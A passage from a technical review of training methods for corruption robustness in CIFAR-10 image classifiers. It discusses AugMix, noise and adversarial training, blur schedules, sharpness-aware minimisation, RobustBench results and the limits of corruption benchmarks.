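The first network also lost 16 points on new ImageNet-style photographs, so the loss was not specific to corruptions. It also depended heavily on the training settings. With a different optimiser and a much lower learning rate, the average loss over the study's eight test sets shrank from 38.1 points to 4.8. The collapse therefore seems to result mostly from fine-tuning too aggressively on too few images. It doesn't contradict the finding that more pre-training data raises the peak on CIFAR-10.1.

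### Would the CIFAR-10.1 pattern carry over to noise or blur?

Effective robustness is measured from a trend, so for the same pattern to appear on a corruption, accuracy on that corruption would need to follow clean accuracy. Fog meets this condition. Between 80% and 95% clean accuracy, the fog trend rises by about 19 points, so a network that starts five points above it could lose its whole lead and still become 14 points more accurate on fog. For Gaussian noise, the trend rises by less than one point over the same range, so a network could lose a five-point lead only by becoming at least four points less accurate on noisy images. That would be a real loss of accuracy, like the one Merlin and colleagues saw at high severities. Most blurs lie between these two cases.

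Pre-training would also have to teach the network something useful about the corruption. Pre-training on varied photographs plausibly helps with other photographs, but it may do little for noise. Before the last round of fine-tuning, Hwang and colleagues' network pre-trained on two billion images beat the one pre-trained on 14 million on six of eight shifted test sets, but it was 3.5 points worse on ImageNet-C. They attribute the ImageNet-C gap to the training recipe used with the 14 million images, which altered the images' brightness and contrast.

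Enlarging CIFAR-10-C images to 224 pixels turns their noise into coarse blotches, unlike the fine grain in ImageNet-C, so whatever a network learned about fine grain in pre-training may not help. A CIFAR-10 image can contain at most 16 pairs of light and dark stripes across its width, and smooth enlargement adds almost no finer detail. An ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide can contain 112 pairs.

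Finally, fine-tuning would have to remove the advantage, which it doesn't always do even on natural images. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned one network on ImageNet, its lead vanished on new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. But it kept part of its lead on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, and on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings and other artistic renderings. The two-feature example suggests how an advantage on noise could disappear even if the features stay fixed, as the last layer gives more weight to the features that work best on clean images. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning only the last layer and testing the network on each corruption every few hundred steps.

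## Which changes to training make the final network more robust?

Training on varied, altered versions of the images greatly improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and need not lower accuracy on clean images. Noise, small adversarial perturbations and blurred training images also help, but they usually reduce clean accuracy. Optimizing for flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss, brings smaller gains. The experiments on timing suggest that altered images should be used throughout training, because much of the benefit fades if they appear only at the start.

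### AugMix

The AugMix method of Hendrycks and colleagues makes new versions of every training image in three steps:

1. Pick one to three operations at random, such as a rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of colour levels, and apply them one after another. This sequence is a chain.
2. Make three chains from the same original image, and average their results with random weights w.
3. Blend this average with the original in a random proportion m.

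$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the three chains turn it into 80, 150 and 100. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 105, and if m is 0.6, the final value is 102. A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, but averaging several short chains and mixing in the original gives variety with less risk of this. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, including changes to contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur.

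The second part of AugMix is a consistency loss. The program makes two mixed versions of each image and runs them through the network with the original. If p, p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the three versions and M is their average, the loss is

$$\ell(p, y) + \lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the original image. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the weight of the consistency term. If the network assigns "cat" a probability of 90% for the original and one mixed version but 30% for the other, with the rest assigned to "dog", the terms in brackets average 0.19. The average is zero when all three sets of probabilities are the same. To keep the total loss low, the network therefore has to give the same answer for different versions of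 an image, as well as the correct answer for the original.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with other methods on four network designs. Cutout blanks out a square patch, Mixup averages two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. AutoAugment applies operations chosen by an automatic search. For this comparison, the researchers removed the operations that overlap with the test corruptions.

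| Training method | Clean error | Corrupted error | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 23.6 |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% | 25.3 |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 25.3 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 9.9 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0% | 26.0% | 21.0 |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 18.3 |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 7.4 |

AugMix more than halved the error on corrupted images without raising the average error on clean ones. Cutout and CutMix did slightly better than standard training on clean images but slightly worse on corrupted ones, so a method that improves accuracy on new clean images doesn't necessarily make a network more robust.

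Most of AugMix's gain comes from its random operations. With standard training, a Wide ResNet had an error of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C. Applying one chain of random operations to each image cut this to 17.0%. Mixing several chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%. More mixing is not always better, since combining AugMix with Mixup raised the error to 13.3%.

The improvement extended to every corruption and severity, including noise, which was not used in training. When Hendrycks and colleagues added single wave patterns to the test images, a Wide ResNet trained with AugMix was much less sensitive to medium and high frequencies than one trained without it. One likely reason is that averaging an image with shifted and rotated copies weakens its fine detail, so the network learns to depend less on that detail.

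The main drawback is that the consistency loss requires the network to process three versions of every image, so each training step takes about three times as much computation. Later methods extended mixing to artistic style, spatial distortions and spatial frequencies, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

### Noisy training images

Adding noise to a small share of the training images can make a network much more robust to that noise. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with noise or blur in 0 to 100% of the training images, and repeated each setting ten times. When salt-and-pepper noise replaced a fifth of the pixels in every test image, a network trained on clean images was about 25% accurate. With the same noise in 10 to 20% of the training images,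 accuracy rose to about 91%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from about 92% to 91% at the higher noise strengths. Strong blur reduced clean accuracy more, especially when it affected a large share of the training images.

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues conclude that a little noise improves a network's ability to generalise. But they tested each network on the kind of corruption it had trained on, so a simpler explanation is that the network learned to handle that corruption from a few thousand examples. Their experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to fog or JPEG compression.

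RobustBench lists a network trained with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. It was 93.2% accurate on clean images and 85.0% on the full CIFAR-10-C benchmark, where ordinary networks of similar size reach about 75%. However, Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Raising accuracy on the three kinds of noise from 50% to 85% would by itself add 7 points to the average, so most of the roughly 10-point gain could come from those three corruptions.

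In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) provide better evidence that training with noise helps with other corruptions. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, and after every five epochs on clean images, they added noise to every image for one epoch. They report the error on CIFAR-100-C both with and without the noise corruptions.

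| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean error | Corrupted error | Corrupted error without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.7% | 52.6% | 47.1% |
| With Gaussian noise | 24.9% | 47.5% | 43.2% |
| With impulse noise | 24.8% | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| AugMix | 25.2% | 36.9% | 34.6% |
| AugMix with Gaussian noise | 24.9% | 35.3% | 33.9% |

Training with noise reduced the error on blur, weather and digital corruptions by 3 to 4 points, so it has some general benefit. AugMix reduced it by 12.5 points, and adding Gaussian noise to AugMix reduced it by less than one further point.

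A short calculation suggests how noise could help with other corruptions. For small Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σ, the average loss on noisy images is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+n)\big] \approx \ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{tr}(H)$$

where tr(H) adds up how sharply the loss curves as each pixel value changes. Training on noisy images is therefore roughly the same as training on clean ones with a penalty on this curvature. A network with less curvature changes its answer less abruptly when an image changes, whatever the cause. The approximation is reliable only for small changes, though, and in one of the experiments impulse noise replaced about 65% of the pixel values.

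The improvement on clean images depends on limiting the influence of the noisy epochs. Wiemann and colleagues scaled the weight updates in those epochs to 40% of their typical size in clean epochs. Without scaling, Gaussian noise lowered the error on corrupted images further, to 43.1%, but raised the error on clean images to 27.6%.

### Why small adversarial perturbations work better than large ones

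Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on common corruptions, but it works best when the attacker may change each image only slightly. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained 18-layer ResNets with attack budgets from 1 to 12. The budget is the largest change allowed to any colour value, out of 255. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C and against an attack with a budget of 8.

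| Training budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.6% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 88.1% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| Corrupted accuracy | 66.0% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.0% | 7.7% | 19.4% | 36.2% | 48.8% | 52.5% |

In adversarial training, a larger perturbation budget raises accuracy under attack, but accuracy on corrupted images peaks at a budget of 2 and then falls by more than 12 points. A budget of 2 was also the best of those tested on a Wide ResNet. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, had already found that a budget of 1 worked better than one of 8.

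The column for standard training (a budget of 0) exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training. Sridhar and colleagues list 50 epochs for that network and a first learning-rate cut at epoch 75, so its learning rate was never lowered. A well-trained standard network gets about 95% accuracy on clean images and 75% on corrupted ones. Compared with that, adversarial training with a budget of 2 gains about 7 points on corrupted images and loses about 6 on clean ones. Comparisons between the nonzero budgets are more reliable because those networks all trained for the same number of epochs.

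Training on small perturbations probably helps by stopping the network from relying on very faint patterns, which noise and blur also destroy. It can't help by exposing the network to changes as large as common corruptions, because the perturbations are too small. An attack with a budget of 2 moves an image by at most 2/255 × √3,072, or 0.43, and a budget of 8 allows at most 1.7, while the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C moves an image by about 2.2.

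Attacks with large budgets probably remove useful information too. If two parts of an image differ by 60 levels, the strongest contrast setting in CIFAR-10-C reduces the difference to 9. An attacker with a budget of 8 can erase a difference of 16 levels by changing both parts, so a network trained against such attacks has little reason to use a difference of 9. An attacker with a budget of 2 can erase only 4 levels. This can't be the full explanation, because larger budgets lowered accuracy on almost all the corruptions.

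Sridhar and colleagues offer another explanation, based on ReLU, a common function in neural networks that sets negative values to zero. On corrupted images, the inputs to the last ReLU were, on average, further from zero in networks trained with small budgets. A corruption would then be less likely to switch an output on or off. They measured only this association, so the distance from zero could result from some other change that makes the networks robust.

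Kireev and colleagues also developed a method called relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing a network's internal responses to them. RLAT adds small perturbations to the image and to the outputs of some layers, each in a direction calculated to raise the loss, and trains the network on the result. An 18-layer ResNet trained this way was 84.1% accurate on CIFAR-10-C and 93.1% on clean images. This is almost as good as training with Gaussian noise in half of each batch, although RLAT doesn't use any of the test corruptions.

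RLAT also works well with AugMix. Without the consistency loss, AugMix alone gave the same kind of network 86.6% corrupted accuracy and 95.0% clean accuracy. Adding RLAT raised corrupted accuracy to 88.5% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Large adversarial perturbations don't seem to add anything. In Yoo and Yoon (2025), *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, combining AugMix with adversarial training at a budget of 8 gave a corrupted error of 15.4%, versus 15.2% for AugMix alone.

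### Starting with blurred images

Newborns see only coarse shapes, and their vision sharpens over months and years. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, imitated this in a 200-epoch training run on CIFAR-10. They blurred all the images with a Gaussian 2 pixels wide for the first 13 epochs, used mostly a 1-pixel blur for the next 27, and used mostly sharp images for the remaining 160.

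In early tests, networks quickly got worse at classifying blurred images once they began training on sharp ones. Raj and colleagues therefore kept including some images at the earlier levels of blur, in proportion to the number of epochs each level had lasted. In the final 160 epochs, 80% of the images were sharp, 13.5% had the milder blur and 6.5% had the stronger blur.

The table gives averages over three runs.

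| Network | Clean error, standard | Clean error, blur first | Corrupted error, standard | Corrupted error, blur first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 6.1% | 6.8% | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 5.2% | 6.9% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-56 | 6.6% | 10.4% | 28.7% | 20.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 14.7% | 16.9% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.1% | 7.7% | 17.0% | 16.4% |

All five designs improved on corrupted images and got worse on clean ones. The 56-layer ResNet had both the largest gain and the largest drop. The ConvNeXt, a more recent design that was already fairly robust, lost as much on clean images as it gained on corrupted ones.

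The 18-layer ResNet improved on most kinds of corruption, including noise, frost, snow and glass blur, but its accuracy fell on brightness and contrast. Raj and colleagues suggest that blurring removes the sparse detail in dark images. Low contrast also reduces the differences between neighbouring areas, and blur in training would not prepare a network for that.

Raj and colleagues also improved results by combining blurring with other kinds of augmentation. With RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations, adding blurring reduced the error on corrupted images from 18.8% to 14.6% but raised the error on clean images from 5.0% to 6.1%. Adding blurring to Mixup or adversarial training gained less than half a percentage point, so these methods may make a network robust in much the same way as blurring does.

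### Does it matter when the altered images appear?

Raj and colleagues argue that blurring images early is important because it makes the network learn broad shapes before fine detail. Their own comparisons give little support to this. They trained the 18-layer ResNet on several other schedules:

| Schedule | Clean error | Corrupted error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Blur first, with some blurred images throughout | 6.6% | 17.6% |
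| 20% blurred images throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Share of blurred images falling gradually | 6.3% | 20.3% |
| Blur for the first 20 epochs only | 20.2% | 23.5% |
| Sharp first, blur later | 15.0% | 36.0% |
| All images blurred throughout | 67.7% | 68.2% |

Blurring 20% of the images throughout training, in no special order, gave a lower clean error than the full method and a corrupted error that differed by only 0.4 points. That difference is smaller than the 1.2 points between the two figures Raj and colleagues report for their own method on this network, 18.8% and 17.6%. So there is no good evidence that starting with blur adds anything to mixing in blurred images throughout.

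Blur in the first 20 epochs alone brought only a small gain on corrupted images and left a clean error of 20%, even after 180 epochs on sharp images. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the network forgetting what it had learned from the blurred images, but that should not make it worse on sharp ones. Earlier work by Alessandro Achille and colleagues may offer a better explanation. They argued that blurred images at the start of training can permanently reduce a network's accuracy. However, the full method also starts with blurred images, and its clean error was only 6.6%. Someone should repeat the experiment before drawing conclusions from such a large difference.

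The reversed schedule did badly, but it also gave the network far more blurred images, because its longest phase had the strongest blur. The result therefore doesn't show that blur is harmful late in training.

Wiemann and colleagues compared schedules for adding noise to CIFAR-100 training images. Networks trained on noisy images and then clean ones lost their robustness late in training, while those trained in the reverse order ended with poor accuracy on clean images. Alternating between clean and noisy images gave the best final accuracy on both. Soon after each switch, accuracy fell sharply on the kind of image the network was no longer training on. These results come from single runs with very strong noise, but they agree with the results for blur.

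Altered images therefore seem to help mainly when they appear until the end of training, or at least keep returning. Early training may still have a lasting effect. Yang and colleagues' EPS freezes the shallow layers early, whereas a blur or noise schedule lets every layer adapt to the latest images. To measure the effect of timing directly, researchers could train several networks with the same number of blurred images, either concentrated in the first, middle or last fifth of training or spread evenly throughout.

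### Flat minima

Another approach changes the weight updates instead of the training images. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, and that minimum can be sharp or flat. For example, if the loss near a sharp minimum is 50w², where w is the distance of one weight from its best value, moving that weight 0.1 away from its best value raises the loss by 0.5. If the loss near a flat minimum is 0.5w², the same move raises it by only 0.005. Researchers have long suspected that networks at flat minima do better on new data.

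Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat minima by minimising the worst loss within a distance γ of the current weights θ:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\ \ell(\theta+\Delta)$$

At each step, the program moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest and calculates the gradient there. It then restores the original weights and updates them using that gradient. This takes about twice the computation of an ordinary step.

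Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) gives small gains on CIFAR-10-C. In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), SAM raised the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet from 74.8% to 76.6% over all 19 corruptions, and an improved version, XSAM, reached 76.8%. SAM improved accuracy by about 4 points on blur and 2.5 on noise, but made no difference on weather. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) also reports consistent gains from SAM, with a best result of 76.0% for the same architecture. SAM does not appear to reduce accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, Wiemann and colleagues found that it lowered the error on clean images from 25.7% to 25.0%, though the error on corrupted images hardly changed (52.3%, compared with 52.6%).

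Yoo and Yoon propose that flat minima also explain why augmentation works. A small change to a network's weights can have the same effect on its output as a small change to the image. For a single unit with output wᵀx, changing the weights by Δ adds Δᵀx to the output, changing the image by δ adds wᵀδ, and we can usually choose δ to make these equal. They argue that if augmentation teaches a network to give the right answer for every image within some distance of the original, the loss should also stay low for a range of weights around the trained ones. They then use an existing theorem whose upper limit on the error on shifted images is lower for flatter minima.

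The proof assumes that augmentation can produce every image within a small distance of the original. AugMix doesn't meet this condition. Its three chains use at most nine random strengths, and the mixing adds three more independent numbers, so for any given choice of operations the altered images vary along at most 12 dimensions, while CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. Gaussian noise can change an image along all 3,072, so it fits the theory better, yet AugMix works better in practice.

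The guarantee is also weak. Yoo and Yoon's measurements on CIFAR-100 imply a flat region about 260 times smaller than the range of images covered.

Yoo and Yoon also tested their account on a Wide ResNet with five kinds of augmentation. PixMix blends training images with other pictures, while DeepAug and StyleAug use separate networks to redraw images or change their style. To measure flatness, they averaged the loss after adding random noise to the weights, so a lower value means a flatter minimum. The second column gives the share of altered CIFAR-100 images within a distance of 0.5 of the original, and the other columns are for CIFAR-10.

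| Augmentation | Share close to the original | Loss with noisy weights | Clean accuracy | Corrupted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.01 | 90.3% | 30.5% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 0.37 | 95.8% | 10.6% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 0.52 | 95.6% | 15.2% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 0.46 | 95.8% | 19.7% |
| StyleAug | 0.0% | 1.14 | 90.6% | 30.5% |
| DeepAug | 0.01% | 0.71 | 80.9% | 31.9% |

The three methods that helped most also led to the flattest minima on this measure, which supports the account. But they also raised clean accuracy by more than 5 points, so part of their benefit may come from better accuracy in general. PixMix is harder to explain. Yoo and Yoon write that denser coverage brings larger gains, but PixMix had the lowest error on corrupted images while producing very few images close to the originals.

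The measures of flatness can also give conflicting results. On another of the three measures Yoo and Yoon used, DeepAug had the flattest minimum of all, although it had the highest corrupted error. On two of the three, adversarial training with a budget of 8 had sharper minima than standard training, but its corrupted error was more than 6 points lower. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that augmentation made minima sharper.

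Augmentation probably doesn't improve robustness mainly by finding flat minima. If it did, SAM, which optimizes for flat minima directly, should achieve much of the same gain, but it improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by about 2 points, compared with around 16 for AugMix. Flatness may still accompany robustness or contribute a little to it.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

As of August 2025, RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-10-C listed 23 networks. The newest entries dated from 2022, so the top scores may no longer be records. The table below shows a selection. "Extra data" means training used data from outside CIFAR-10, directly or indirectly.

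| Training method | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Extra data | Trained on a test corruption, according to RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of networks with 95% of their weights removed | 96.6% | 92.8% | No | No |
| NoisyMix | 96.7% | 92.8% | No | No |
| Adversarial augmentation | 94.9% | 92.2% | Yes, indirectly | No |
| AugMix, with 95% of the weights removed | 96.7% | 90.9% | No | No |
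| RLAT with AugMix | 94.8% | 89.6% | No | No |
| AugMix | 95.8% | 89.1% | No | No |
| Adversarial training, total change up to 0.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | Yes | No |
| Gaussian noise in half of each batch | 93.2% | 85.0% | No | Yes |
| Adversarial training, budget of 8 | 85.3% | 76.4% | No | No |
| Standard training | 94.8% | 73.5% | No | No |

The best networks lose only about 4 points under corruption, compared with 21 for the standard one. They are also more accurate on clean images, so improving robustness doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. For comparison, recomputing the batch-normalisation averages during testing raises the standard network's accuracy to about 86% without retraining.

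NoisyMix's score may have the same problem as the noise-trained network's, although RobustBench doesn't mark it. The paper's full title mentions "noise injections", and training with these may have helped the network on the benchmark's Gaussian noise if the two are similar.

The third adversarial entry in the full list to use a total change of up to 0.5 is a very large Wide ResNet that also appears with a budget of 8, which allows a total change of up to 1.7. Neither version used extra data, so they allow a direct comparison of attack sizes. With the smaller limit, the network was 84.9% accurate on corrupted images and 90.9% on clean ones, compared with 76.4% and 85.3% with the larger limit. Extra data raised the corrupted accuracy of the version with the smaller limit to 87.7%, so some of the leaderboard's differences reflect the amount of data and not the training method.

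## What can a CIFAR-10-C score not tell us?

A high score on CIFAR-10-C shows that a network can handle 15 particular corruptions, applied one at a time to small images. It doesn't show how the network would do on other kinds of corruption, or on real photographs with several faults at once. The score is also likely to be too high if researchers used it to choose the network.

### Training images that resemble the test

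Most of the best methods alter the training images, and researchers usually leave out operations that are also test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution may not be enough. They trained each CIFAR-10 network on overlaid copies of images, altered by one type of operation, and tested it on motion blur, which none of the networks had trained on. Those trained on geometric changes such as shifts did much better than a standard network, probably because overlaid copies of a shifted image look like a blur. Colour changes brought no gain.

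To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a Wide ResNet with standard training. If h(x) is that layer's output for an image x, the average change in h describes a transformation t:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big]$$

They then drew 100,000 random transformations A from a training method and found the one closest to the average effect of a corruption c:

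$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Mintun and colleagues call d the minimal sample distance. Suppose the layer has two outputs, a corruption changes them by (3, 1), and three training transformations change them by (0, 0), (2.5, 1) and (−4, 2). The distances from the corruption's change are 3.2, 0.5 and 7.1, so d is the smallest, 0.5. The average of the three training changes is much further away, at 3.5, but a network can learn from a few relevant examples. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in the training images, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images had that noise.

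They trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. The rank correlation between d and the error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and 0.90 for impulse noise. It was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). In a further experiment with AugMix's transformations, training on only about 100 of those closest to the test corruptions worked slightly better than using the full variety, while training on the most distant ones raised the error by about 5 points. This suggests that the correlation is not only due to more varied training both reducing d and helping in other ways.

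Part of the effect comes from batch normalisation. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained on clean images and changed only the averages stored in its batch normalisation layers to fit the altered images. The network's error on corrupted images still correlated with d, though less strongly.

### A test with unfamiliar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues also built a second benchmark, CIFAR-10-C̄ ("C-bar"). They wrote 30 new corruptions and picked the ten least like those in CIFAR-10-C, including checkerboards, ripples, sparkles and coloured fringes. They set the severities so that a standard network would make about as many errors as on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives averages over ten runs. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images.

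| Training method | Error, CIFAR-10-C | Error, CIFAR-10-C̄ | Gain over standard, CIFAR-10-C (points) | Gain over standard, CIFAR-10-C̄ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0% | 27.1% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 10.0 | 3.3 |

AutoAugment kept 80% of its gain, AugMix 70% and Patch Gaussian only a third. Patch Gaussian's remaining gain comes from a single corruption, blue noise, on which it cut the error from 42.9% to 9.0%. On the other nine, its average error was 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for standard training and 16.7% for AugMix. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise is similar in concept to impulse noise, and that their measure may have missed this.

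The new corruptions don't seem harder in general, since the standard network did equally well on both sets. On the ImageNet versions, robust networks that did not rely mainly on altered training images also did not do consistently worse on the new corruptions. So AugMix's improvement is mostly real, but its CIFAR-10-C score overstates how well it handles unfamiliar corruptions.

Broad methods kept more of their gains, probably because a varied set of training images is more likely to include something like a new corruption. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) similarly found that networks trained on noise that changes only some of the pixels became very robust to that noise but less robust to other kinds, while training on several kinds together worked much better.

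### Several corruptions at once

Real images often have more than one fault, but each CIFAR-10-C image has only one corruption. *DRIVE-C* (2026), which presents a driving dataset with one corruption per clip, acknowledges the same limitation and gives the examples of rain with a partly covered lens and low light with motion blur. Covering every ordered pair of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions, each at any of five severities, would take 15 × 14 × 25 = 5,250 test sets instead of 75.

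In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images with one of six corruptions: low contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a quarter-turn or a swirl. They then tested it on 160 combinations of two to six of these corruptions. The network was almost as accurate on single corruptions as on clean images, and far better than chance on pairs. Accuracy fell with each added corruption and was rarely above chance with five or six. No pair reached the accuracy for clean images, not even inverted colours with a quarter-turn, which together destroy no information.

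The failure with five or six corruptions matters less than the losses on pairs, because images with that many corruptions are hard to recognise and unlikely to occur. Three of the six corruptions are also unlike anything in CIFAR-10-C. Mason and colleagues trained with three random seeds but chose one to present, so small differences between their methods are uncertain. Their best method added a separate module to undo each corruption, but it needs to know which corruptions an image has.

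Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, combined salt-and-pepper noise with Gaussian noise or a rotation. Training on such pairs gave about the same average accuracy as training on single corruptions (87.4% against 87.1%), though accuracy varied less between test sets. This is weak evidence, because with only 500 images per set, an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of 1.5 points.

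Training on single corruptions can help somewhat with combinations. In *CLEAR* (2026), a model that processes both images and text was trained on one corruption per image. Its accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of three corruptions was 65.8%, compared with 63.2% for the model it was built on. For testing, *SpaceDG* (2026) combines corruptions more realistically than random selection would. It uses six recipes, such as night capture and a wet, moving lens, each with one main fault and milder secondary ones. A similar design for CIFAR-10 would need only a few extra test sets.

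### Equal weights

The average also treats every corruption as equally common. Patel and colleagues' standard 18-layer ResNet averages 70% accuracy over the 15 corruptions. If a website receives only compressed and brightened pictures, in equal numbers, its expected accuracy there is 82%. For a night camera whose pictures are affected in equal shares by Gaussian noise, shot noise and motion blur, it is 66%. Publishing accuracy for each corruption solves much of this problem, because readers can then apply their own weights.

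Anyone using a CIFAR-10-C score still needs to decide how severe each corruption is in practice, and calibration doesn't fully solve that problem. Zhang and colleagues found that, at severity 5, their own calibrated corruptions were often harsher than the four they took from the benchmark.

### Do the gains carry over to real photographs?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Among networks with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. Some corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others, but training on them did not make networks substantially more robust to new photographs.

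This is good evidence against using a corruption score as a measure of general robustness. It is weaker evidence against using corruption benchmarks for their original purpose, because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs that are not especially noisy or foggy. There is little reason to expect a method that helps a network ignore noise to also help it with unusual subjects or backgrounds.

One exception was a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which was 11.2 points more accurate than the trend predicted on ImageNet-R, the set of drawings and other renderings. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the artificial and real changes look alike, which could explain why studies using different datasets disagree. Researchers would need photographs of the ten classes taken in fog, in low light or with a moving camera to test this for CIFAR-10-C. Yang and colleagues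 found small gains on driving scenes, which suggests the benefit on such photographs could be modest.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its score

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy only if nobody has used it to make choices about the model. Suppose a researcher tests 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 73%, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On average, the best score will be about 73.7%, which is 0.7 points too high. The bias is usually smaller for checkpoints from the same run, because they share many of their errors.

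More test images would reduce the bias from tuning a method to particular images, but not the bias from tuning it to the 15 corruptions. For example, if someone tries ten widths of training blur and keeps the one with the best CIFAR-10-C score, that width may suit the benchmark's blurs better than blur in general.

Research on domain generalisation, which trains networks on some kinds of data and tests them on others, has had the same problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls choosing settings on the test data "oracle" selection and recommends that researchers disclose it. It also argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), most of the gains on a dataset of coloured digits vanished when researchers stopped using the test data to choose settings.

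The bias isn't always large. When Rice and colleagues used held-out training images to choose a checkpoint from adversarial training, its error on attacked test images was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that selecting on test data gives less of an advantage when there are several test domains, because one setting can rarely fit them all. CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions should limit the bias somewhat in the same way.

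Yang and colleagues compared freezing epochs on the same corruption benchmarks they used to report results, and they mention no separate validation corruptions in their main text. Every epoch they tried beat standard training, so choosing settings by their benchmark scores can't explain the basic gain from freezing, but it could still inflate the results for their best settings.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing between networks on clean validation images, as *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) does in one of its comparisons on CIFAR-10-C. However, clean accuracy is almost useless for predicting which of several fairly accurate networks is best on Gaussian noise. Choosing on unfamiliar corruptions is more informative, if they aren't too similar to the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues argue that the four extra corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are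 too similar.

### How large is the sampling error?

If a network's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent images is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Accuracy measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points at 95% accuracy, 0.44 at 73% and 0.50 at 50%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so for a score of 73% on one corruption at one severity, the interval is roughly 72.1% to 73.9%.

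It is tempting to put n = 750,000 into the formula for the whole benchmark, which gives a standard error of only 0.05 points. But the benchmark contains only 10,000 photographs. If a network mistakes a strangely posed cat for a dog, it will probably do so in most of the cat's 75 versions. If r is the average correlation between the network's results on two versions of the same photograph, and accuracy is similar for all versions, then

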